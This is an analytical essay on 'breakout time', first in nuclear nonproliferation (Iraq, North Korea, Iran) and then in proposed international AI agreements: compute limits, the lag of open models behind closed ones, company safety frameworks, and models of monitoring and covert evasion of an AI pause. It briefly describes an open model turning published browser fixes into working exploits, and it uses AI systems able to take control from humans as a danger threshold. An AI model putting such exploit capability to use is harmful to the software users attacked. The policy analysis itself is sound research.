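Iraq tried to make a bomb from uranium that inspectors had already counted. In mid-August 1990, two weeks after invading Kuwait, its leaders ordered engineers to take the highly enriched fuel from two research reactors, one French and one Russian. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reconstructs the effort from inspectors' reports, Iraqi documents and interviews. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran the weapons programmes and allowed six months for the job, until the end of February 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported an April target.

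The full text of Albright's history, on exportcontrols.info, lists 175 fuel elements containing 39.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to an average of about 84 percent. That is roughly 33 kilograms of uranium-235, or one and a third significant quantities. The engineers had to dissolve the fuel, extract the uranium and turn it into metal. They also planned to enrich the Russian uranium further in a small cascade of about 50 centrifuges.

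By mid-January 1991 Iraq had built a line for extracting uranium from reactor fuel, in shielded cells at Tuwaitha, the research centre and reactor site outside Baghdad, and had tested it without radioactive material. The centrifuge cascade for enriching the uranium further was far behind. Only about 20 of Iraq's 50 rotors were usable, and a machine for making more was stuck in Jordan because of the UN embargo. Iraqi scientists were calculating whether a bomb could work without the extra enrichment. On 17 January the American-led coalition began bombing and destroyed the extraction line. By then Iraq had cut the ends off one fuel element but had extracted no uranium.

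Nobody outside Iraq had detected the programme. On 27 November 1990 the IAEA announced that it could account for all the safeguarded material in Iraq, as a British minister told Parliament a week later (Hansard 1990). The announcement was accurate, because the fuel had not moved. Preparations had begun three months earlier, but counting the fuel could not reveal any violation.

American intelligence understood the general danger. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes an estimate from the time that Iraq could build a device in six months to a year if it had a supply of highly enriched uranium. But the coalition ended the crash programme without knowing it existed, and outsiders learned of it only after Kamel defected in August 1995.

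Without the war, inspectors might not have caught the diversion until Iraq had processed its most easily handled fuel. They visited Iraq's reactors every six months rather than every month, according to the London Review of Books (1991). This was probably because the IAEA counted only 11.3 kilograms of uranium-235 in the unused fuel, less than half a significant quantity. The next visit would have been in late May 1991. The Iraqis planned to process one fuel element a day, starting with the easiest, so by early May they could have finished the 107 unused or lightly used elements, which held about 22 kilograms of uranium-235.

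The inspectors would then have discovered the loss about four months after it began. Several of them later estimated that Iraq could have finished a device between the middle and the end of 1991. FAS's *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, which summarises IAEA reports, gives a slower schedule, with enough material by the end of 1991 and no assembled device before the end of 1992. Depending on the estimate, other governments would have had between a few weeks and a year and a half to act.

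### North Korea's open dash, 2002 to 2006

In North Korea, detection was immediate. A 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, where IAEA inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the fuel oil shipments it had provided in return for the freeze.

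On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. Ten days later it was breaking seals and disabling cameras that the inspectors had installed, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. In January 2003 it said it was leaving the NPT.

North Korea's used fuel rods held roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for three significant quantities. North Korea said it had finished reprocessing them by the end of June 2003, six months after the inspectors left. At a steady pace, it would have had its first significant quantity after about two months, within the IAEA's range of one to three months for used fuel. The time available to respond may have been even shorter, because an attacker could no longer be sure of destroying the rods once they had been moved. In January 2003, American officials told reporters that satellite images showed trucks at the building where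 the rods were stored.

Other governments took far longer to act. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 12 February 2003. The Council discussed the matter in April and did nothing. Talks among six countries, including China and the United States, began that August. In February 2005 North Korea declared that it had nuclear weapons, and on 9 October 2006 it tested one. The Council imposed its first sanctions on the nuclear programme five days later, nearly four years after the inspectors left.

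More breakout time would probably not have changed this, because the obstacles were political and military. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and South Korea opposed an attack. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq, which it did in March 2003. China supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel and resisted sanctions that might bring down its government. American officials also believed that North Korea already had one or two bombs, so destroying the rods would not have removed the threat. A breakout time of one year, or even three, helps only if some government is willing to act.

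### Matching the margin to the response

Economic pressure on Iran worked slowly. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after Natanz was exposed, and Iran accepted the interim deal in November 2013. Even measured from July 2012, when the European Union's oil embargo took full effect, the pressure took almost 17 months to produce the deal, and the election of a new Iranian president helped. Sanctions can work faster when they block equipment. The 1990 embargo kept the rotor machine from Iraq within months. But a state that already has its centrifuges and uranium needs few imports to finish a dash.

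Military force can be much quicker. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran a day after the IAEA Board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the war lasted 12 days. Because Israel had prepared long in advance, the case shows how fast a ready force can act, but not how quickly a government can decide. By contrast, the coalition against Iraq in 1990–91 needed five and a half months to assemble its forces and begin bombing.

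The next table adds up the three terms for each response, allowing between a day and a month for detection. The decision times for force are guesses because these cases provide no measurements of them.

| Response | Time to decide | Time to work | Total, with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes by forces already in place | 1 week to 1 month | 2 weeks | 3 to 11 weeks |
| A war for which forces must first assemble | 1 week to 1 month | 5.5 months | 6 to 7.5 months |
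| UN sanctions, until the state gives way | 2 months, by snapback | 17 months or more | 19 months or more |

By these figures, a year is several times what a prepared air force needs but much too short for sanctions to succeed alone. It does leave some time to try pressure before force. If inspectors take a month to detect the dash, snapback takes two more, and the government reserves the last six weeks to decide on and carry out air strikes, sanctions have seven and a half months to work. With a six-month breakout time they would have six weeks, and with the two months that Iran was thought to need in 2014 they would have none.

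This supports Einhorn's view that six months is enough, if the response he has in mind is military. The extra six months were valuable to those who wanted a real chance of avoiding war, though they guaranteed nothing. But FPRI's doubt that a government already racing for a bomb would negotiate is reasonable, and neither Iraq nor North Korea gave up its effort under pressure during such a race.

### Has any state done it?

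In a textbook breakout, a state uses its declared, inspected plants to make enough material for a bomb before anyone can stop it. No state has ever done this by enriching uranium. Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa made the material for their first weapons in plants that the IAEA did not inspect. Iraq planned to secretly extract material from inspected fuel but never did. Iran had the means to attempt a breakout from 2022 to 2025 and did not try.

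North Korea comes closest to an actual breakout. It openly took plutonium from sealed fuel at a known site, despite the risk that others would try to stop it. But it may already have had some plutonium, it left the NPT at the start, and it didn't test a bomb until more than three years after reprocessing the fuel.

The list could be short for several reasons. Inspections may deter breakouts, or states that want a bomb may prefer secret plants, as American intelligence long expected of Iran. It may also be that few states with declared plants want a bomb. The cases are too few to show which explanation is right, and they set only a loose limit on the risk. When an event has not happened in n trials, statisticians commonly use 3 ÷ n as the upper limit on its rate, with 95 percent confidence. If ten states had each run inspected enrichment plants for 30 years without a breakout, that would make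 300 years of operation, and the risk could still be as high as 1 percent a year for each state. Over the fifteen years of the Iran deal's main uranium limits, that is about 14 percent.

Even that limit holds only if the states are alike. Much of the record comes from countries such as Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, which face little of the pressure that Iran does, so it is very weak evidence of what a government that expects to be attacked would do with the same machines.

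## What would breakout time mean for artificial intelligence?

Some researchers who want international limits on AI development have borrowed the idea of breakout time. They want every developer kept far enough from building a dangerous system that governments would have time to step in first. No estimate for AI has the standing that the twelve-month figure had for Iran, because most of the inputs to such an estimate have no agreed definition.

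An AI model depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training the model on large amounts of data. Training runs on specialised chips in data centres. Developers measure compute, the chips and computing time they use, by counting arithmetic operations.

### Four inputs

A breakout time needs a starting capability, a dangerous end point, an actor with given equipment and staff, and a rate of progress. The Iranian calculation had a value for each:

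| Input | Iran under the 2015 limits | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capability | 300 kg of uranium gas at 3.67 percent | The best model the actor can use, and the training methods it knows |
| Dangerous end point | 25 kg of uranium-235 in weapons-grade uranium | Not agreed; candidates include a compute total, a test result and the full automation of AI research |
| Actor | 5,060 IR-1s and the engineers who ran them | A number of chips, a research staff and the AI systems that help them |
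| Rate of progress | 0.9 SWU a year per machine, and an exact formula | Past trends, which may not continue |
| Breakout time | 11.6 months | Anything from days to years, depending on the other rows |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed one way to fill the last column. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that the group measures from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The actor is a leading company that puts half its compute into making models more capable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the time between the two points as 18 months.

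This is a complete definition, but it describes a leading company that nobody tries to stop. A government worried about a smaller or secret project would need different assumptions about the actor. Inspectors also could not weigh a model to see whether it had reached the end point, as they can weigh uranium, and experts might disagree about whether it had.

### The questions researchers have asked

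The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, thinks the present course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe and wants governments to be able to halt it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out about 400 research questions for the institute. They define breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited AI activity. Several of their questions resemble disputes about Iran:

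| Question about AI | Closest question about Iran |
|---|---|
| How long would China or North Korea need to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100, from various starting points? | How long would Iran need to build advanced centrifuges? |
| How long would a state need to build a secret AI data centre? | How long would it need to build a secret enrichment plant? |
| Are AI chips from older factories 1.3 times worse, or five times? | How much does an IR-1 enrich in a year? |
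| How far could a rogue state expand chip production if it made this a top priority? | How fast could Iran reinstall its stored machines? |
| How do unpublished training methods affect breakout time? | How much did Iran gain from running its newer centrifuges? |
| How long does breakout time need to be? | Why twelve months? |

Barnett and Scher leave these questions open. The time their definition measures also depends on where a state starts. A state that has to make its own chips might need many years, while one that already has a data centre could begin a banned training run the same day. Elsewhere they describe breakout time as the time needed "to secretly advance" past the permitted level, which for uranium would be called sneak-out. Breakout and sneak-out are hard to tell apart for AI, because no inspectors watch the known data centres yet.

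Barnett and Scher suggest lengthening breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as Iran removed centrifuges. But they warn that if AI systems can already automate AI research, breakout times "may be very short, even given limited compute". Countries might then have to delete their best models and go back to weaker ones, which Barnett and Scher think would be difficult to verify. They also ask how a halt could survive changes in domestic politics, and note that it would have to be stronger than the Iran deal.

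### Where AI differs from uranium

AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the IAEA and US Department of Energy figures for plutonium differ by a factor of two.

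Breakout time depends heavily on which limit is chosen. Suppose an actor has 10,000 H100 chips, each completing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would pass the lowest limit in three days, a limit of 10²⁵ in about a month and the highest in nearly eight years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. By that estimate, two of the four proposals would have banned a model that went on sale in 2023. Training compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, and the amount needed to train a dangerous model may fall every year.

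Progress in AI can also speed up along the way. Enriching uranium gets easier too, but the separative-work formula gives the remaining work exactly. AI research may get faster as models take over more of it, by an amount nobody can yet predict. Suppose that research on the 18-month route above starts at normal speed and accelerates steadily with each advance in capability, reaching four times that speed by the end. An agreement that froze development halfway would then leave about six months of breakout time instead of the nine its drafters might expect.

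Unlike uranium, weights and algorithms can also be copied. A thief who steals a model's weights gains its full capability at once, though he still needs chips to run it. Barnett and Scher judge that AI companies fall far short of the security needed to stop a determined state. Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is known as distillation. Iran could restore some of its breakout time by shipping uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what left, but a company that deletes a model cannot prove that no copy survives.

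The parties would also differ. Six powers put pressure on Iran, a weaker state with no bomb, whose government ran the whole programme. The leading AI developers are companies, mostly American and Chinese, and an agreement would have to bind the governments most able to resist it. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues for this reason that nonproliferation is an incomplete model. MIRI wants to stop superpowers and corporations from building dangerous AI, as well as keep it from terrorists and rogue states. It compares its plan to a wartime alliance between rivals, which assumes that both the United States and China would come to see the danger as urgent.

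How much these differences matter depends partly on the chips. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nuclear controls were enforceable, at enormous cost, because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Advanced AI has a bottleneck too, since, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. They think governments could track every new AI chip, or in the worst case stop production. That would be tighter control than anyone had over centrifuge parts. But by their count the world already has about 20 million advanced AI chips, and if a dangerous model needs fewer chips each year, controlling new ones will offer less and less protection.

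### An actor with a hundredth of the compute

A simple calculation shows how fast that protection could erode. Suppose the leading developer reaches some dangerous capability, and the compute needed to reach it again then falls by a factor of r each year as methods improve. After t years it has fallen by r multiplied by itself t times. An actor with one hundredth of the leader's compute can match the capability when that product reaches 100:

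t = ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

This assumes that the actor's own compute stays the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a finding that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or four times a year. The last column of the table shows what happens if the smaller actor's compute grows that fast too:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Actor's compute stays fixed | Actor's compute grows fourfold a year |
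|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |

Estimates of r span this whole range. Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold fall each year. Their 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3, so the smaller actor would need between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year, which gives 3.3 years. Aaron Scher of MIRI argued in December 2025 that it might be as high as 60 a year.

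The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's team measured improvements in the basic training of language models. Scher measured how little computing power later developers needed to match an existing model, so his figure also includes better data, further training after the main run, and anything they learned from the leader. A rogue actor would be doing something closer to catching up, so the higher estimates deserve more weight in a breakout calculation. They would apply less well if the leaders stopped publishing and selling access to their models.

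Followers have sometimes caught up faster than even the highest rate predicts. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released less than seven months later, scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index of capability with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. For that gap in compute, the formula gives 13 months with r at 60 and four years with r at 3.

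This comparison is extreme. Epoch labels its Grok 4 estimate speculative, and the two scores are within each other's margins of error. A month after Grok 4's release, OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored it with roughly an eighth of the compute, also by a speculative estimate, so xAI probably used its chips inefficiently. But a rogue actor would also be catching up with real models, some of which will have used more compute than they needed.

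### How far open models trail closed ones

A more direct measure of catching up is the lag between closed and open-weight models, which is the time from the release of the best closed model to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the models unobserved.

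Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models released since January had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, examined hacking skills in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

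AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and they lack the active defenders a real network might have.

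Estimates from other dates and tests are broadly similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave four to eight months for general capability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the group's own findings:

| Who, and when | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General capability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
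| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would make Epoch's four months nearly eight. The post also acknowledges that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

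The gap between open and closed models also tends to be wider on harder tests. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a newer open model could not carry out the most difficult attacks on the Chrome browser in a joint test by the two institutes. AISI had warned in July that its figures might not hold for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that showed some of the largest jumps in hacking skill it had seen.

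The lag between closed and open models supplies all four parts of a breakout definition, which is rare for AI. The start is a closed model's release, the end is the release of an open model that matches it, the actor is the best open developer, and the rate is observed. But a violator of an agreement would be trying to pass the leader, and the lag only measures how fast well-funded companies follow a leader that keeps advancing and whose products they can study.

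If the leading AI developers stopped today, developers of open models who were free to continue would probably match them within a year. A covert project could then start from the leaders' level by downloading a free model, whereas Iran had to enrich all of its own uranium. An agreement that relied on a year of breakout time would therefore have to restrict open releases as well as secret projects, or count the year from the best model that anyone can download.

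### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the lag is more useful for preparing than for intervening. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls it an "adaptation buffer", the time between a few well-resourced companies reaching a dangerous capability and that capability becoming cheap and widespread. She argues that trying to stop the spread altogether would be unrealistic and would push governments towards authoritarian controls, and that society should use the time to strengthen its defences.

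Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent, and argue that controlling who builds AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. AISI uses the same reasoning when it describes the lag in hacking skills as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

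A buffer is long enough if defenders can finish their work before it ends. Four to seven months may be enough to find and repair many flaws in major software, although hospitals and utilities often take much longer to install the repairs. Epoch AI's list also includes a case in which users had no buffer, because the repairs revealed the flaws. In October 2026 researchers gave the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users of the browser. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

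Defences against biological weapons would take longer, since vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation need years. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up in every field, because some technologies are much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. MIRI agrees with Toner that dangerous capabilities are hard to contain while the leading models keep improving, but concludes that governments should halt that improvement. The disagreement is therefore about whether governments can do so. If they cannot, there will be a few months to prepare at most, and Toner's advice to use them well is sound even for people who expect them to be too few.

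### Margins in the companies' own rules

AI companies have also set safety margins, because they test models for dangerous capabilities at intervals and a model could cross a danger threshold between two tests. The IAEA faces the same problem when it decides how often to count a state's plutonium.

Early company policies measured the interval between tests in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase. It also aimed to set the tests so that a model would fail them at least a sixfold increase before it became dangerous. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

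Anthropic's margin can be converted into time using the growth rates assumed for the smaller actor. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold, and a sixfold margin lasts almost nine months. If algorithms become 60 times as efficient each year, the margin lasts about four months. Anthropic fixed the size of the margin, so the time it gained depended on how fast the field was moving.

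Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, is a comprehensive rewrite built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A safety margin is of little use if a company keeps going after it runs out, and competition is most likely to cause that when the field is moving fastest.

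OpenAI's framework now has two main levels for each type of danger. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In hacking, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

OpenAI went from High to Critical in about seven months. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it released the model on 5 February 2026, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. This may be the nearest thing to an observed breakout time for a dangerous AI capability, since the start, the end and the developer are known, and the developer was working at its normal pace. But it is one case, and OpenAI made both judgments itself. OpenAI also applied the High label as a precaution, so if GPT-5.3-Codex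 had not yet reached that level, the true interval was shorter.

OpenAI also had much less than seven months' notice that Astra in particular would reach the Critical level. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It confirmed the level 25 days later.

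## How much time would an AI agreement give its parties to answer a violation?

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, a proposal for pausing AI development used the Iran deal as its model. Its author argued that governments should pause AI development well before it becomes dangerous, at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to build a system that could take control from humans or help individuals kill on a mass scale.

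The target is longer than Iran's twelve months because nobody can estimate AI progress as precisely as uranium enrichment. The aim is for the true breakout time to be at least a year. If it were only a third of the estimate, a three-year estimate would still leave a year to respond, but a one-year estimate would leave four months, which might not be enough.

Pausing AI development at its late-2026 level would probably miss this target. The author expects AI systems to become able to improve themselves without human help within one to two years at the current pace, and would therefore delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. But nobody can delete the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which the author estimates are only six to eight months behind. On these figures, deleting the leading models would raise breakout time to between 18 and 32 months. Limits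 on chips would have to make up any shortfall, and they could, because the one-to-two-year estimate is for the leading companies using all their computing power, and a smaller project would be slower.

The proposal also allows the limit to change. If someone leaked a much better training method, an international authority could lower the permitted level and order companies to destroy their newest models. The Iran deal had no such provision. But an adjustable limit would let officials order the destruction of products worth billions of dollars based on an estimate, and experts could not agree even on the simpler question of how fast Iran would reinstall a thousand stored centrifuges.

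### Did the Iran deal fail for outside reasons?

The author says the Iran deal broke down for reasons largely unrelated to its use of breakout time. That is mostly right, since the official estimate of breakout time was still about a year when the United States left the deal.

However, two of Trump's objections did concern how negotiators used breakout time: the limits would expire, and a target measured in months of enrichment did not cover missiles or Iran's allies. An AI pause with no end date would avoid the first objection, but disputes over trade or Taiwan could still end it.

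The author also thinks China would be an easier partner than Iran, because its relations with the United States have been less hostile. But the Iran deal limited only Iran's nuclear programme, so the United States gained no head start by leaving. Under an AI pause, both countries would stop, and either could cheat or leave to get ahead. The danger depends on how quickly a country that did so could overtake the other.

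### How long would a rival need to catch up?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this race in *Agreements Have a Clock*. One country leads another by six months. Both continue safety research but agree to stop making their AI systems more capable. Gan then asks what happens if the follower secretly starts again.

The model measures capability along the AI Futures Project's 18-month route, from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at an AI that surpasses human experts. The follower advances in two ways:

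follower's speed = its own research + δ × the gap to the leader

The second term is diffusion, which is what the follower learns from the leader through publications, products and leaks. In Gan's baseline, the diffusion rate δ is 10.6 percent a month, and diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to learn, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

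A follower that is six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. If its own research runs at a constant speed a and the gap at the start is G, the time it needs is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × G ÷ a

The quantity u measures diffusion relative to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, or 12 months for a six-month lead. It takes only six months if u is near zero, meaning that the follower relies almost entirely on its own work.

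Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which shortens the catch-up time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but it does research twice as fast. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

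The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. It corresponds to breakout time in the detection condition for Iran, except that it keeps shrinking. Suppose the two countries agreed at the outset that inspectors must find any violation within a year. If the follower began cheating at month 12 and the inspectors found out ten months later, the inspectors would have met that standard, but the follower would have been ahead for more than a month.

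### What each side will pay to catch a cheat

Inspectors may not catch a violation at all, so Gan also asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. He gives each country a score for four outcomes:

| Outcome for one country | Score |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

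The scores combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe. Gan sets that chance at 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Without monitoring, each country scores higher by advancing, whether or not the other does, so both race and end up with 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get if neither advanced.

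With monitoring, a country that cheats and is caught in time falls back to the race and its score of 1.0. Cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspectors can reach 32 percent with modest effort if they have a long window, but they have to work harder as it shrinks. Gan measures their effort by how many findings a month they would make, on average, while a violation was under way:

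findings needed per month = 0.383 ÷ response window in months

The rate of findings also has an upper limit, because neither country will accept monitoring that takes away more than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan assumes that monitoring subtracts 27 from each country's gain for every finding a month, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. The lower limit equals this upper limit when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.9 months, and a voluntary agreement cannot hold if the window is any shorter.

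| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Score from cooperating, after paying for monitoring | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

Gan's main result is that the window passes 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a violation, but each country would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

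The model's minimum level of monitoring, 0.383 ÷ window, is so low that a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. If governments insisted on catching nine violations out of ten in time, they would need 2.3 ÷ window. At Gan's monitoring cost, that would require a window of 41 months, longer than even the September proposal's two to three years. Governments that fear a catastrophe may well want that assurance, and Gan's dates don't provide it.

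### What moves month 18.9

Gan calls the example illustrative. He assumed the scores and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values he put on survival and control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he fitted the diffusion rate to them. Month 18.9 is therefore no forecast of how long a treaty would last, but changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

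| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower, still six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never holds |
| The leader would end up with 55 percent of control after a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
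| A leader that cheats needs only 12 months of full-speed progress to win, and its own window shrinks too | 12.4 |
| Both sides commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The route from 0 to 1 takes 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |

The cost of monitoring and the growth of compute matter most, and the speed of AI progress hardly matters. This helps negotiators, who can influence the cost of monitoring and might limit the number of chips. If the parties froze their stocks of chips as well as their models, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink during the pause. Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed, so his model does not cover such an agreement.

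Gan's definition of a successful violation, that the follower passes the leader's frozen level, is also open to question. In his own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader but still loses the race, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches 1 first. The 6.9-month threshold matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it against the other before the race ended.

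### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, sets out a much more detailed plan. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. The group calls this Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The pause alone would last five years, longer than an agreement lasts in any version of Gan's example.

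Plan A relies on knowing where the chips are. According to a news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5 percent of them at audited sites. They would need one to two years to develop the verification technology, and the plan assumes that for about ten years nobody could build computing power that inspectors cannot track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could start immediately with simpler methods, such as visiting data centres to count the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. It also suggests that devices built into the chips could later report their location remotely.

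The plan's median estimate is that a competently run Chinese covert project, a hidden effort that breaks the agreement, could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. The plan states that an American one could probably do about the same, though perhaps neither government would try. In its scenario, the world's compute equals about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, so 0.5 percent would equal one million. The untracked 1.5 percent would equal three million, so the estimate also assumes that a cheating government could gather only a third of what inspectors had missed.

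About half of the 200 million would be doing AI research, so a covert project would have roughly a hundredth of the research compute. Based on the published range for how fast methods improve, it would need one to four years to match what the leaders could do when it began. The plan slows the improvement of methods, which would give the parties more time. But it also requires companies to publish their training methods, and one of its authors estimates that 38 percent of all progress would leak to covert projects in a usable form, compared with 7 percent under strict secrecy. He accepts this because openness would let outside experts check whether new systems are safe.

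He puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or forces the others to abandon it, at around 20 percent. A colleague puts the chance that the deal breaks down or degrades significantly within its first ten years at about 50 percent, which is a constant risk of nearly 7 percent a year. These are personal judgments, but ranking breakdown as the more likely outcome seems reasonable. The Iran deal lost its most powerful member 28 months after it took effect, without any secret violation.

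### How many chips could stay hidden?

Other proposals limit the size of training runs directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher of MIRI and colleagues, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model above 10²³. It would also bring any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. The paper sets out a staged route to the full treaty, because governments would first have to find the chips that companies already own.

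The limit on clusters gives the parties more time to respond than the limit on training does. The next table shows how long a hidden group of chips would need to pass 10²⁴ operations and 10²⁷, the highest limit among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared. It assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip and ignores the difficulty of linking many chips together.

| Hidden H100s | Where the number comes from | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
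|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown point | 3 days | 8 years |
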